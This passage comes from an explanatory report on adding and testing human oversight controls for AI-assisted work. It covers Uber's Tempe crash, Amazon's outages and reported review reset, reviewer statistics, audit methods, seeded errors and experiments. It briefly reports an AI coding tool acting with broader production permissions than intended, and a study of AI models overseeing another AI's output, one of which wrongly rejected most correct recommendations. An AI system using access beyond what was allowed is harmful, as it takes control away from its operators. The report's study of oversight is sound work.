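| Extra approval | The supervisor must also approve payments above £5,000, where the limit used to be £10,000 | Stop errors that a more senior person would recognise | Work queues up behind a few people |
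| Second reviewer | A colleague repeats the clerk's check | Stop errors that the clerk missed | Both may miss the same errors |
| Narrower permissions | The agent can no longer pay suppliers abroad | Stop a whole class of action, even if nobody is watching | Blocks legitimate work too |
| Logging | The system records who approved each payment and what they looked at | Help people find and trace errors afterwards | Useless if nobody reads the log |
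| Training | Clerks learn how to spot duplicate invoices | Help people who lacked the knowledge | Gives them no more time or authority |
| Slower release | Each update runs at one site for a week before the others get it | Limit how far a new fault spreads | Delays urgent repairs as well |

Narrower permissions are usually the best control to add first, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a small outage in December 2025 after an engineer used Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. According to Amazon, the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required.

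Amazon says it responded with numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an AI agent. The review adds little if a teammate as hurried as the engineer can approve the access and the agent can then act without restriction. Removing permissions the engineer never needed would more directly address the cause Amazon gave.

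Slower release also helps when an organisation can't tell in advance what will go wrong. Suppose an update makes the invoice agent misread one invoice in 100, and each of the manufacturer's three sites handles 2,000 invoices a week. Trying the update at one site would limit the first week's errors to about 20 instead of 60. Someone still has to check the results before the week ends, or the other two sites will get the fault anyway.

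Training is popular because it is quick to arrange and requires no change to the system, but here it would help only clerks who didn't know that suppliers send duplicates.

### The operator Uber removed and put back

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe in March 2018 led the company to add several controls. It had removed one a few months before the crash. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

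Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that this change had allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

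The change made each driver's job harder, because the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed a second person who could spot hazards and whose presence, in the NTSB's view, reminded the driver to pay attention. That view is plausible, because the driver in Tempe spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She would have found that much harder with a colleague in the next seat.

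Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible breach. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine of them. These breaches should have warned managers that the ban was not enough. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

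The car had also lost some of its technical safeguards. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. When Uber's software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false, which also gave the driver a chance to take over. If a crash had become unavoidable by then, the software would not brake hard, even to soften the impact.

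The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid hitting her. The driver looked up about one second before the impact. Uber was relying heavily on one person's attention. It had removed the colleague who helped the driver stay attentive, and it rarely used the camera that could have shown whether the driver was paying attention.

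Uber's response included all three kinds of change:

| | What Uber did after the crash |
|---|---|
| Temporary restrictions | Stopped all tests on public roads the next day, then restarted nine months later on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before |
| Repairs to the car and its software | Made the software expect people to cross away from crossings, remember where an object had been, and brake at once in an emergency; kept Volvo's emergency braking on |
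| Retrofitted controls | Put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor, limited driving to four hours a shift, expanded training, and set up a separate safety department |

Uber's new camera system seems particularly well designed. The old one helped only if a supervisor looked through hours of video. The new one sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to the supervisor, who then has a short recording to examine. Uber also let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

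The repairs are easier to test than the added controls. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. It had no similar way to test the effect of adding a second operator. Uber also made many changes at once and drove a much shorter, slower route, so a crash-free record afterwards could not have shown which changes had helped.

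The NTSB concluded only that the second operator and the camera system began to address the failures of oversight. It thought Uber's organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. These included a company-wide safety management system, which Uber expected to take four to five years to introduce fully. Restoring the second operator was much quicker, partly because Uber had used two people before.

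### How much a second reviewer adds

Uber's two operators had different jobs, but organisations often add a second person to repeat the same check. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer catches 70% of the agent's wrong payments. A colleague, who is just as good, then checks everything the clerk has approved. The clerk misses 30% of the errors. If the colleague is no more likely to miss an error because the clerk missed it, the colleague misses 30% of those:

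0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The colleague's check cuts the share of errors that escape from 30% to 9%, but each extra error takes a lot of work to catch if errors are rare. If one payment in 100 is wrong, 1,000 payments contain ten errors. The clerk catches seven, and the colleague catches about two more in nearly 50 hours of checking at three minutes a payment. That is about 24 hours of work for each extra error caught, which is worthwhile if the errors are £10,000 frauds but not if they are £50 overpayments.

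The figure of 9% assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same information. If 20 in every 100 errors are invisible on the approval screen, perhaps because the purchase order itself is false, each person can still catch 70 by finding 70 of the 80 visible ones. But both miss all 20 invisible errors, as well as one in 64 of the visible ones (one in eight multiplied by one in eight), or 1.25 more. About 21% of the errors therefore escape, more than twice the original estimate.

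The colleague may also rely on the clerk. If the colleague sees the clerk's approval of a payment and simply agrees half the time, the colleague catches only 35% of the errors that the clerk missed. The share that escapes is then 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In one of the breast-screening studies, second readers were less likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from a colleague than when it came from AI, so this deference may be hard to avoid.

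Diffusion of responsibility can also affect the clerk. If the clerk's detection rate falls from 70% to 50%, and the colleague still agrees without looking half the time, 32.5% of the errors escape (0.5 × 0.65). That is slightly more than the 30% that escape when the clerk reviews alone.

| | Share of errors that escape |
|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 30% |
| Clerk and colleague, fully independent | 9% |
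| A fifth of errors invisible to both | 21% |
| Colleague agrees without looking half the time | 19.5% |
| Both of these problems | 26% |
| Colleague agrees half the time, and the clerk catches only 50% | 32.5% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate which changes could help. The company can hide the clerk's decision until the colleague has recorded their own, which makes it harder for the colleague to defer to the clerk. It can also give the colleague different evidence, such as the warehouse's record of what the supplier delivered, which might reveal a false purchase order. Asking the colleague to check the same screen more carefully would not catch errors that don't show there.

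A second person can also make the first one more careful. If the clerk's detection rate rises to 80% because someone is watching, and the colleague checks independently, 6% of errors get past both of them. The NTSB seems to have expected a similar effect from Uber's second operator, but that operator sat beside the driver. A colleague who sees a finished approval an hour later probably has a much weaker effect.

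### Staff, records and workarounds

Organisations rarely have spare reviewers when they add a check. If they split the existing reviewers' time between two rounds of checking, the result can be worse than one careful round. In the earlier staffing example, a careful reviewer caught 80% of errors and a hurried one caught 50%. Even if two hurried reviewers worked independently, together they would catch 75%, less than the careful reviewer alone.

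Extra approval work tends to fall on senior people, because they have the knowledge and authority to refuse. Suppose one senior engineer on a software team must approve every AI-assisted change by six less experienced colleagues. If each colleague makes five changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take ten hours a day. The senior engineer will either rush or hold everyone up, and won't have time to fix whatever made the reviews necessary. The team could reserve senior approval for changes to the most important systems and let experienced mid-level engineers review the rest.

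Missing records make it difficult to choose a control or to judge it afterwards. Uber, for example, kept records of spot-checks only when supervisors found a breach, so it could not say how many recordings they had watched. Finding 18 offenders in 20 checks would suggest that nearly every driver was using a phone, while finding 18 in 2,000 would suggest a much smaller problem. Organisations that want a before-and-after comparison need to start counting errors before they add the control, although delaying it is hard to justify if the errors are dangerous.

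People also find ways around a check that slows them down. An engineer may split one large change into several small ones that need less review, or ask a friendly teammate for a quick approval. Some workarounds are reasonable. If the website is down and the only approver is asleep, a good engineer will probably want to fix it first and explain later. An added control therefore needs an official emergency route, with each use recorded and reviewed the next day. If staff use that route every week, managers should suspect that the normal one is too slow.

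### Amazon's reported 90-day reset

Amazon's online shop had several serious outages in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The company's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March, and two accounts of what followed have circulated since.

The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing described a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, among other factors, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shop, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for a meeting, and only the earlier one mentioned AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon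 puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Business Insider reported a broader set of controls. According to NDTV's description of them, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to have two people review a change, document it in an internal approval tool, and pass automated checks against the company's reliability rules. *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, adds that senior leaders would audit the systems. Treadwell called the measures temporary and said they would introduce "controlled friction" while the company worked on more durable safeguards.

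In a public correction of the Financial Times' report, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. A spokesperson told Canadian Occupational Safety that the meeting was routine (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

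The two accounts could both be true. Amazon denied a rule about engineers who use AI, and the reported reset applied to important systems however the engineers had written their code. Under the reset, an engineer changing the checkout page would have needed two reviewers whether they had used AI or typed every line by hand.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports the senior sign-off as a fact, but Amazon denies that any such rule exists. Treadwell might have proposed it and then dropped it, or the Financial Times might have misunderstood a narrower instruction, but outsiders can't tell without the full email.

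People also disagree about how far AI was to blame, partly because of wording. "AI-assisted changes" covers much more than "AI-written code" and could include an engineer acting on an AI tool's advice. Somebody may have deleted the reference to AI because it was an awkward truth, or because it was a mistake in a draft. Amazon's claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because by its own account the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon emphasises that its systems let one person's error spread too far. That was probably the more important fault to fix, but the AI tool's advice is still relevant.

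The reported causes matter more than the argument over blame when choosing controls. According to NDTV, the AI tool contributed to an outage on 2 March in which about 120,000 orders were lost. This is probably the incident involving the outdated wiki. A second reviewer who knew the current procedure might have prevented the outage, but one who checked the same wiki would have found the same wrong answer. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

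Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, more than fifty times as many. According to the internal documents, the cause was a change somebody made to the live site without using the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had a suitable control, and adding another reviewer to a process does not catch changes that bypass it. The most useful parts of the reset may therefore have been the compulsory approval tool and the automated checks, as long as engineers could not release a change without them.

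Amazon was also asking for more review while it was cutting staff and encouraging engineers to use AI. It had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 the following January. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* mentions a reported target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If AI helps each engineer produce more changes, two reviews for every change could take up much of the remaining engineers' time. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cut hundreds more jobs in its retail business in October 2026, including some in engineering. Nobody has shown that the cuts caused any outage or weakened the reset, but they make it reasonable to ask who was doing the reviews.

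Amazon's 90-day reset began in March and should have ended in June. Amazon does not appear to have published how many bad changes the extra reviews stopped, how much they slowed engineers down, or which measures it kept. In October it revised its description of the software engineer's role. Terkowitz (2026) stresses in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters more than the tools an engineer uses, which is consistent with Amazon's denial that it had a special rule for AI.

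Shoppers reported more trouble on Black Friday, 27 November 2026. International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday* reported that one tracker counted 1,452 complaints in an hour, when about 62 would have been normal. Amazon had not confirmed a cause that morning, and heavy traffic could have caused the complaints as easily as a bad code change. To judge the reset's effect, Amazon would have to compare the outages caused by code changes before, during and after it, adjusting for the number of changes its engineers made in each period.

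## How to measure whether an added control works

Several months after adding the search for duplicate invoices, the manufacturer's head of finance operations has to decide whether to keep it. She could ask whether the search is well designed, whether the clerks actually do it, and whether the company now pays fewer bills twice. Auditors have established methods for answering the first two questions. The third is harder to answer, but it is the one that matters under Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight.

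### How auditors test a control

Auditors of American listed companies test financial controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect the errors it targets when people with enough authority and competence carry it out as written. It has operating effectiveness if such people do carry it out as written. The duplicate search would fail on design if it covered only the past three months but some suppliers sent their bills again after four. It would fail on operation if clerks skipped it whenever the bank's deadline was close.

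Auditors often begin with a walkthrough. They follow one invoice from the supplier's email to the company's accounts, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important step, they ask the person doing the work what the procedure requires and what happens to other kinds of invoice. They might learn from one such conversation that the post room gives paper invoices a new reference number, so the search never matches them with the emailed copies. This is a design fault that the clerks could not overcome by working more carefully.

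Auditors can use four methods to test whether the control operates. The table lists them in the PCAOB's order, from weakest evidence to strongest.

| | At the manufacturer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the clerks how they do the search | They may describe the rule and not what they do |
| Observation | Watch them for an hour | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read the search records for a sample of payments | The clerk may have run the search without reading the results |
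| Re-performance | Repeat the search for the sample and compare the results | The sample may contain no duplicates |

Under the standard, asking people about a control is never enough on its own to show that it works. Auditors get stronger evidence by testing more cases over a longer period, but a monthly control will have operated only three times in its first 90 days, which gives them very little to test. They should also vary their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. An occasional lapse doesn't necessarily mean that a control has failed.

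The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) adds two warnings that apply well to AI. A signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review worked, and for many AI systems the only record of a review is a click on "approve". Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors to catch.

The alert also covers how precise a review is. If a manager compares each month's total payments with the budget and investigates differences above £50,000, she won't notice a £900 duplicate, however diligently she does this. Inspectors had also seen auditors test a few of a company's sites and assume the rest were the same. If the manufacturer's three sites search for duplicates in different ways, a good result at one is weak evidence about the others.

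### Why a control can pass both tests and still not help

Some controls pass these tests without reducing harm. Auditors judge a design mostly by reasoning about what it could catch, and this reasoning may be wrong. Re-performance is a partial check, but a weak one when errors are rare. If 1% of approved payments are wrong and an auditor repeats the check on 25 of them, there is a 78% chance that all 25 are correct, in which case the result would be the same for a careful clerk and one who approved everything without looking.

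The control may also be redundant. If the bank's software already stops most duplicate payments, the clerks could carry out a well-designed search perfectly and still save the manufacturer almost nothing. AS 2201 generally lets auditors skip testing redundant controls, because their job is to decide whether the controls as a whole are good enough, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the redundant control.

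The standard also covers only errors large enough to distort a company's accounts. An AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants may never cause such an error, so an organisation that borrows the auditors' methods has to decide which harms to count.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Experiments need people who know how to design them, and the organisation may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. This could be a heavy burden for a small company, but Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that, without testable standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

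### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations already record how often reviewers change or reject the AI's output, so this override rate is a convenient measure of oversight. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 payments, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments rejected | 12 | 2 |
| Correct payments rejected | 8 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 10% |
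| Errors that get through | 8 | 18 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think the clerks were equally good, and both clerks would meet a 2% target.

The override rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the agent improves and makes only five errors in 1,000 payments, Clerk A will catch about three of them and still reject about eight correct payments, so the override rate will fall from 2% to 1.1%. The agent's improvement causes this fall, but a tired clerk who had begun to approve everything could produce the same figures. The agreement rates in Utah's prescribing pilots have the same weakness unless someone checks who was right when the physician and the AI disagreed.

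To complete the table for real work, someone has to find the correct answers. Checking the 20 rejected payments takes about an hour. The errors that Clerk A missed are harder to find because there are only eight among 980 approvals. If a supervisor rechecks a random 10% of the approvals, there is a 43% chance that the sample will contain none of the eight.

### Ability to discriminate and readiness to reject

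Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two factors that both affect the override rate. Sensitivity is a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (the hit rate) and F the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects (the false-alarm rate). Then

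sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. Clerk A's d′ is about 2.65 and Clerk B's is about 0.8. A lower c means the reviewer is more inclined to reject.

A supervisor could ask Clerk A to be more suspicious. If the clerk lowers the criterion far enough to catch 80% of errors but gets no better at telling errors from correct payments, then under the model the clerk will catch four more errors but also reject about 34 correct payments instead of eight, delaying 26 more. The override rate will rise from 2% to 5%.

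The distinction helps managers choose a remedy. A reviewer with low sensitivity probably needs better information, more time or more practice. A reviewer who can see the problems but seldom rejects anything may fear blame or have got used to errors being rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets become less willing to report one, so their hits and false alarms both fall.

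How readily a reviewer should accept an AI's advice depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake and on how accurate the AI is. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person who is about as accurate as the AI does best with no overall bias towards accepting or rejecting its advice. If the AI is more accurate, the person does better by accepting its advice more often. A company that rewards every override could therefore make its results worse.

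*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a test can mislead if it includes only errors. The researchers had five AI models, as overseers, check another AI's restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the overseers could always see a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much the recommending AI appeared to say about its own checking.

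The AI overseers caught at least 99% of the errors, however detailed the descriptions were. But as the descriptions became more detailed, one overseer went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. In a test with only errors, it would have looked almost perfect. Two of the five models hardly changed, so the effect is not universal even among AI models, and people may react differently. Still, any test of reviewers should include correct cases as well as wrong ones, and should ask reviewers for their reasons. In 98% of the catches in this study, the overseers named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, which shows that they had found the errors and were not just rejecting everything.

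### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real work to measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes. The company knows where the errors are, so it can tell which ones reviewers missed without rechecking thousands of approvals.

The best-known precedent comes from airports, where threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. American officers who miss a monthly target also have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the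 US Congress's audit agency.

If the manufacturer plants 60 wrong invoices and the clerks catch 42, their detection rate is 70%. With so few invoices, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 80% using the Wilson method. Planting four times as many would roughly halve the interval's width, giving a range of 64% to 75% at the same detection rate. If the clerks catch 48 out of 60 after a training course, the improvement could be due to chance, so the manufacturer can't be confident that the course helped.

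Results for individuals are much less certain. If ten clerks see six seeded errors each, a clerk whose true detection rate is 70% has about a one in four chance of catching three or fewer. A manager who disciplined everyone scoring 50% or less would punish many good reviewers.

Collecting enough cases also takes time, because seeded errors must be rare for the work to resemble normal work. If one payment in 100 is seeded, a test with 60 seeded errors requires 6,000 payments. One clerk checking 600 payments a week would take ten weeks, but ten clerks could finish in one week.

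#### Making the errors realistic

If reviewers can tell which errors were seeded, the test measures the wrong skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 projected images. The officers judged 34% of the images to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, but they warn that officers could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

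The manufacturer could avoid some of this by copying errors its agent has made and changing the names and amounts. It should include easy and hard errors of several kinds and report the results for each kind separately, because a control that catches 90% of misread totals may still miss false bank details.

Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and told the students afterwards what they had missed. But when students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added displays.

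The company should take the possibility seriously, even though experienced clerks differ from students looking for letters. If it plants only duplicate invoices, the clerks may get better at finding duplicates but not other errors, and their score would then overstate how well they catch those other errors. If the company stops planting errors once the score is good, performance may drop again.

Projected images also test only whether an officer reads the screen correctly. To test the whole checkpoint, American authorities send people through with hidden weapons or imitation explosives. The manufacturer could have someone post a false invoice from outside to see whether the post room, the agent, the clerk or the supervisor stops it. In both kinds of test, the software must block the test payment if everybody approves it.

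An organisation can have a testing programme and still learn little from it. GAO found that some American airports had failed to report required test results between 2009 and 2014, and that officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, also found that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable.

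#### Keeping reviewers' trust

To keep clerks' trust, the company should tell them about the planted errors, explain what it will do with the results, and use the early results to improve the screen and the workload. If clerks expect punishment for every miss, they may warn each other about planted invoices or reject anything slightly unusual. The company could detect these needless rejections by also planting some invoices that look odd but are correct.

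### What a clean sample proves

A company may also want to know how many errors remain after all the checks. The manufacturer could recheck 500 randomly chosen payments that the clerks have approved. Even if all 500 are correct, the true error rate could still be above zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 500 cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases:

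3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%

The three sites together handle 6,000 invoices a week, so a sample of 500 with no errors is compatible with about 36 wrong payments every week. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether those errors are £20 overpayments or £10,000 frauds.

The rule also assumes that whoever rechecks the payments catches every error. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit rises to 0.75%, or 45 wrong payments a week. The rechecker should therefore have better evidence than the clerk did.

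### Whether the control caused the improvement

Suppose the manufacturer had four serious payment incidents in the quarter before it added a control and one in the quarter after. That is a 75% drop, but if nothing had really changed, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about 19% of the time. Each of the five incidents would have been equally likely to occur in either quarter, like a coin toss, and six of the 32 possible results put no more than one incident in the second quarter.

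Even the 19% from the simple calculation is too favourable to the control if the company added it because of the four incidents. If incidents occur at random, averaging two a quarter, about one in seven quarters will have four or more. If managers add a control after each of these quarters, the next quarter will have fewer than four incidents 86% of the time, even if the control does nothing. It will have one or none 41% of the time, more than twice the 19%.

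Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any control look effective if managers introduce it after a spike. A longer baseline helps, so the manufacturer could compare the new quarter with the average of the previous two years, which one bad quarter would affect much less. It could also count errors that are less serious but more common, which would give clearer evidence as long as the control should reduce them too.

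#### Comparing sites

A long baseline can't separate the control's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as an update to the agent, so the company needs a comparison group. Suppose one site starts the duplicate search and its duplicates fall from 30 to 18 per 10,000 payments, while at two sites that have not started it they fall from 28 to 22. Duplicates fell by 12 at the first site and by six at the others, so the best estimate of the search's effect is a reduction of six per 10,000 payments.

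This estimate is valid only if all the sites would have improved by the same amount without the control. That is doubtful if the manufacturer chose the first site because it had just had its worst month. Choosing the first site by lot would make the comparison fairer.

If every site needs the control eventually, the company can introduce it one site at a time, in random order. Sites still waiting for the control serve as a comparison. This fits a cautious rollout, and staff may accept it more easily than a test in which some sites never get the control. But three sites provide little evidence. They can be ordered in only six ways, so even if duplicates fell at each site exactly when the search began, there would have been a one in six chance of the order matching those drops by luck.

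#### Assigning payments at random

The company can learn much more by choosing at random which individual payments get the added control. To test a second review, software could send a random half of the approved payments to a second reviewer and the rest straight to the bank. Apart from the second review, the two groups should be alike, even in the kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

The first clerk should not know which payments a colleague will also check, or they may check those less carefully. But hiding this also prevents the company from measuring how expecting a second check affects the first clerk's work. To measure that effect, the company would have to choose at random which whole teams or whole weeks get the second check, which gives it fewer units to compare.

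Seeded errors make such experiments much cheaper. If 1% of payments are wrong and a second reviewer raises the share of errors caught from 70% to 85%, the manufacturer would need about 31,000 ordinary payments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Somebody would also have to recheck them all. The manufacturer would need only about 240 seeded errors, half of them with a second reviewer. The result would be less convincing if the seeded errors didn't resemble real ones, so a company could run this experiment first and then confirm the result on a smaller sample of real payments.

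### Counting delay, wrong rejections and displaced work

A control that reduces errors may still do more harm than good. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, argues that the most basic test of oversight should compare what happened with what would have happened without intervention. If a test shows that human oversight doesn't prevent harm, he thinks nobody should rely on it.

Suppose each wrong payment that Clerks A and B stop saves £1,000, each correct payment they reject costs £50 in delay and extra work, and checking 1,000 payments takes 50 hours at £20 an hour.

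| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping wrong payments | £12,000 | £2,000 |
| Cost of rejecting correct payments | £400 | £900 |
| Cost of the clerk's time | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Net benefit | £10,600 | £100 |

Both clerks have the same override rate, but Clerk B's work is barely worth paying for. If each wrong payment cost the company only £100, Clerk A would also do more harm than good.

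In medicine or recruitment, a company can't easily express every consequence in money, but it can list the consequences separately and let the people responsible weigh them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports measures that researchers proposed at a 2025 seminar, including costs, overseers' mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight.

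Averages can hide the worst delays. A new approval rule may add only 20 minutes to a typical payment but hold up one in 50 for three days because the approver is on holiday. The company should therefore record the average wait, the longest waits and how many payments missed their due date.

Displaced work is easier to overlook because it may appear in another department's figures. If a supervisor spends an extra hour a day on approvals, the company should ask what the supervisor has stopped doing. It should also look for errors that have moved to work the control doesn't cover. After it starts requiring a second approval above £5,000, a sudden increase in payments of £4,900 would suggest that people are splitting bills to avoid the rule. The error rate among large payments might then fall while the company's total losses stayed the same.

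### How to test a 90-day review rule

A company planning something like Amazon's reported 90-day reset could build a test into it. Suppose a retailer has 300 important software systems and wants two people to review every change to them for 90 days. It could divide the systems at random into three groups of 100, while ensuring that each group has a similar mix of busy and quiet systems and a similar record of past failures. Each group would follow the rule for 90 days, with the start dates staggered a month apart.

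| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Days 91–120 | Days 121–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Normal review | Normal review |
| Group 2 | Normal review | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Normal review |
| Group 3 | Normal review | Normal review | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Two reviewers |

The first 60 days provide the cleanest comparison, because some systems have the rule and others do not yet have it. The last 60 days show whether failures return when the rule ends. If they don't, the engineers may have formed better habits, or the rule may never have mattered. If a system is so dangerous that it needs the second reviewer immediately, the company should leave it out of the comparison and apply the rule from the first day.

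Serious outages are too rare to be the main measure, so the company could count changes that engineers have to reverse because they caused a fault. Suppose each group makes 4,000 changes every 30 days, and 2% of them normally have to be reversed. Over the first 60 days, each kind of review would cover 12,000 changes. Engineers would reverse about 240 changes under normal review, and about 180 under review by two people if the second kind of review prevented a quarter of those reversals. If the changes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But a badly built system may fail repeatedly, so the analysis should compare whole systems as well as individual changes. It should also include changes that bypassed review, since they are part of how the rule works in practice.

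Engineers who don't know which rule applied should decide whether a change caused each fault. The company could also plant known faults in some proposed changes, automatically block their release, and include sound changes that look suspicious. This would show whether two reviewers catch more faults or merely reject more changes. The company should also record how long changes wait, how often engineers use the emergency route, and what other work the reviewers put off.

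The auditors' tests would still be useful. If the company finds no difference between the groups, it needs to know whether the second reviewers opened the changes and had time to read them. If they approved most changes within seconds, the company would learn that it had failed to carry out its rule, but not whether careful review by two people works.

Before the trial starts, managers should write down what result would persuade them to keep the rule. They might require at least a quarter fewer reversals, with a typical delay of less than four hours and no increase in emergency changes. They should also agree to extend the rule to every system early if serious outages become much more common on the systems without it.

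## What tests of human review have found

Few companies have published tests of their own reviewers, so most of the evidence comes from academic experiments and from medicine.

### Warning people that an AI system may discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a large experiment to test whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI system from affecting who got a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

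The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received some money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict these results from the applicants' personal details. The "generic" systems could use gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems could not use gender or nationality.

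In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair AI's grades for each applicant, and a third saw a generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The people who got this warning were as likely to follow their AI as the people with the fair AI. Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

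This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute these results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Automation bias explains the results poorly, because most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own prejudices. That seems right, but participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

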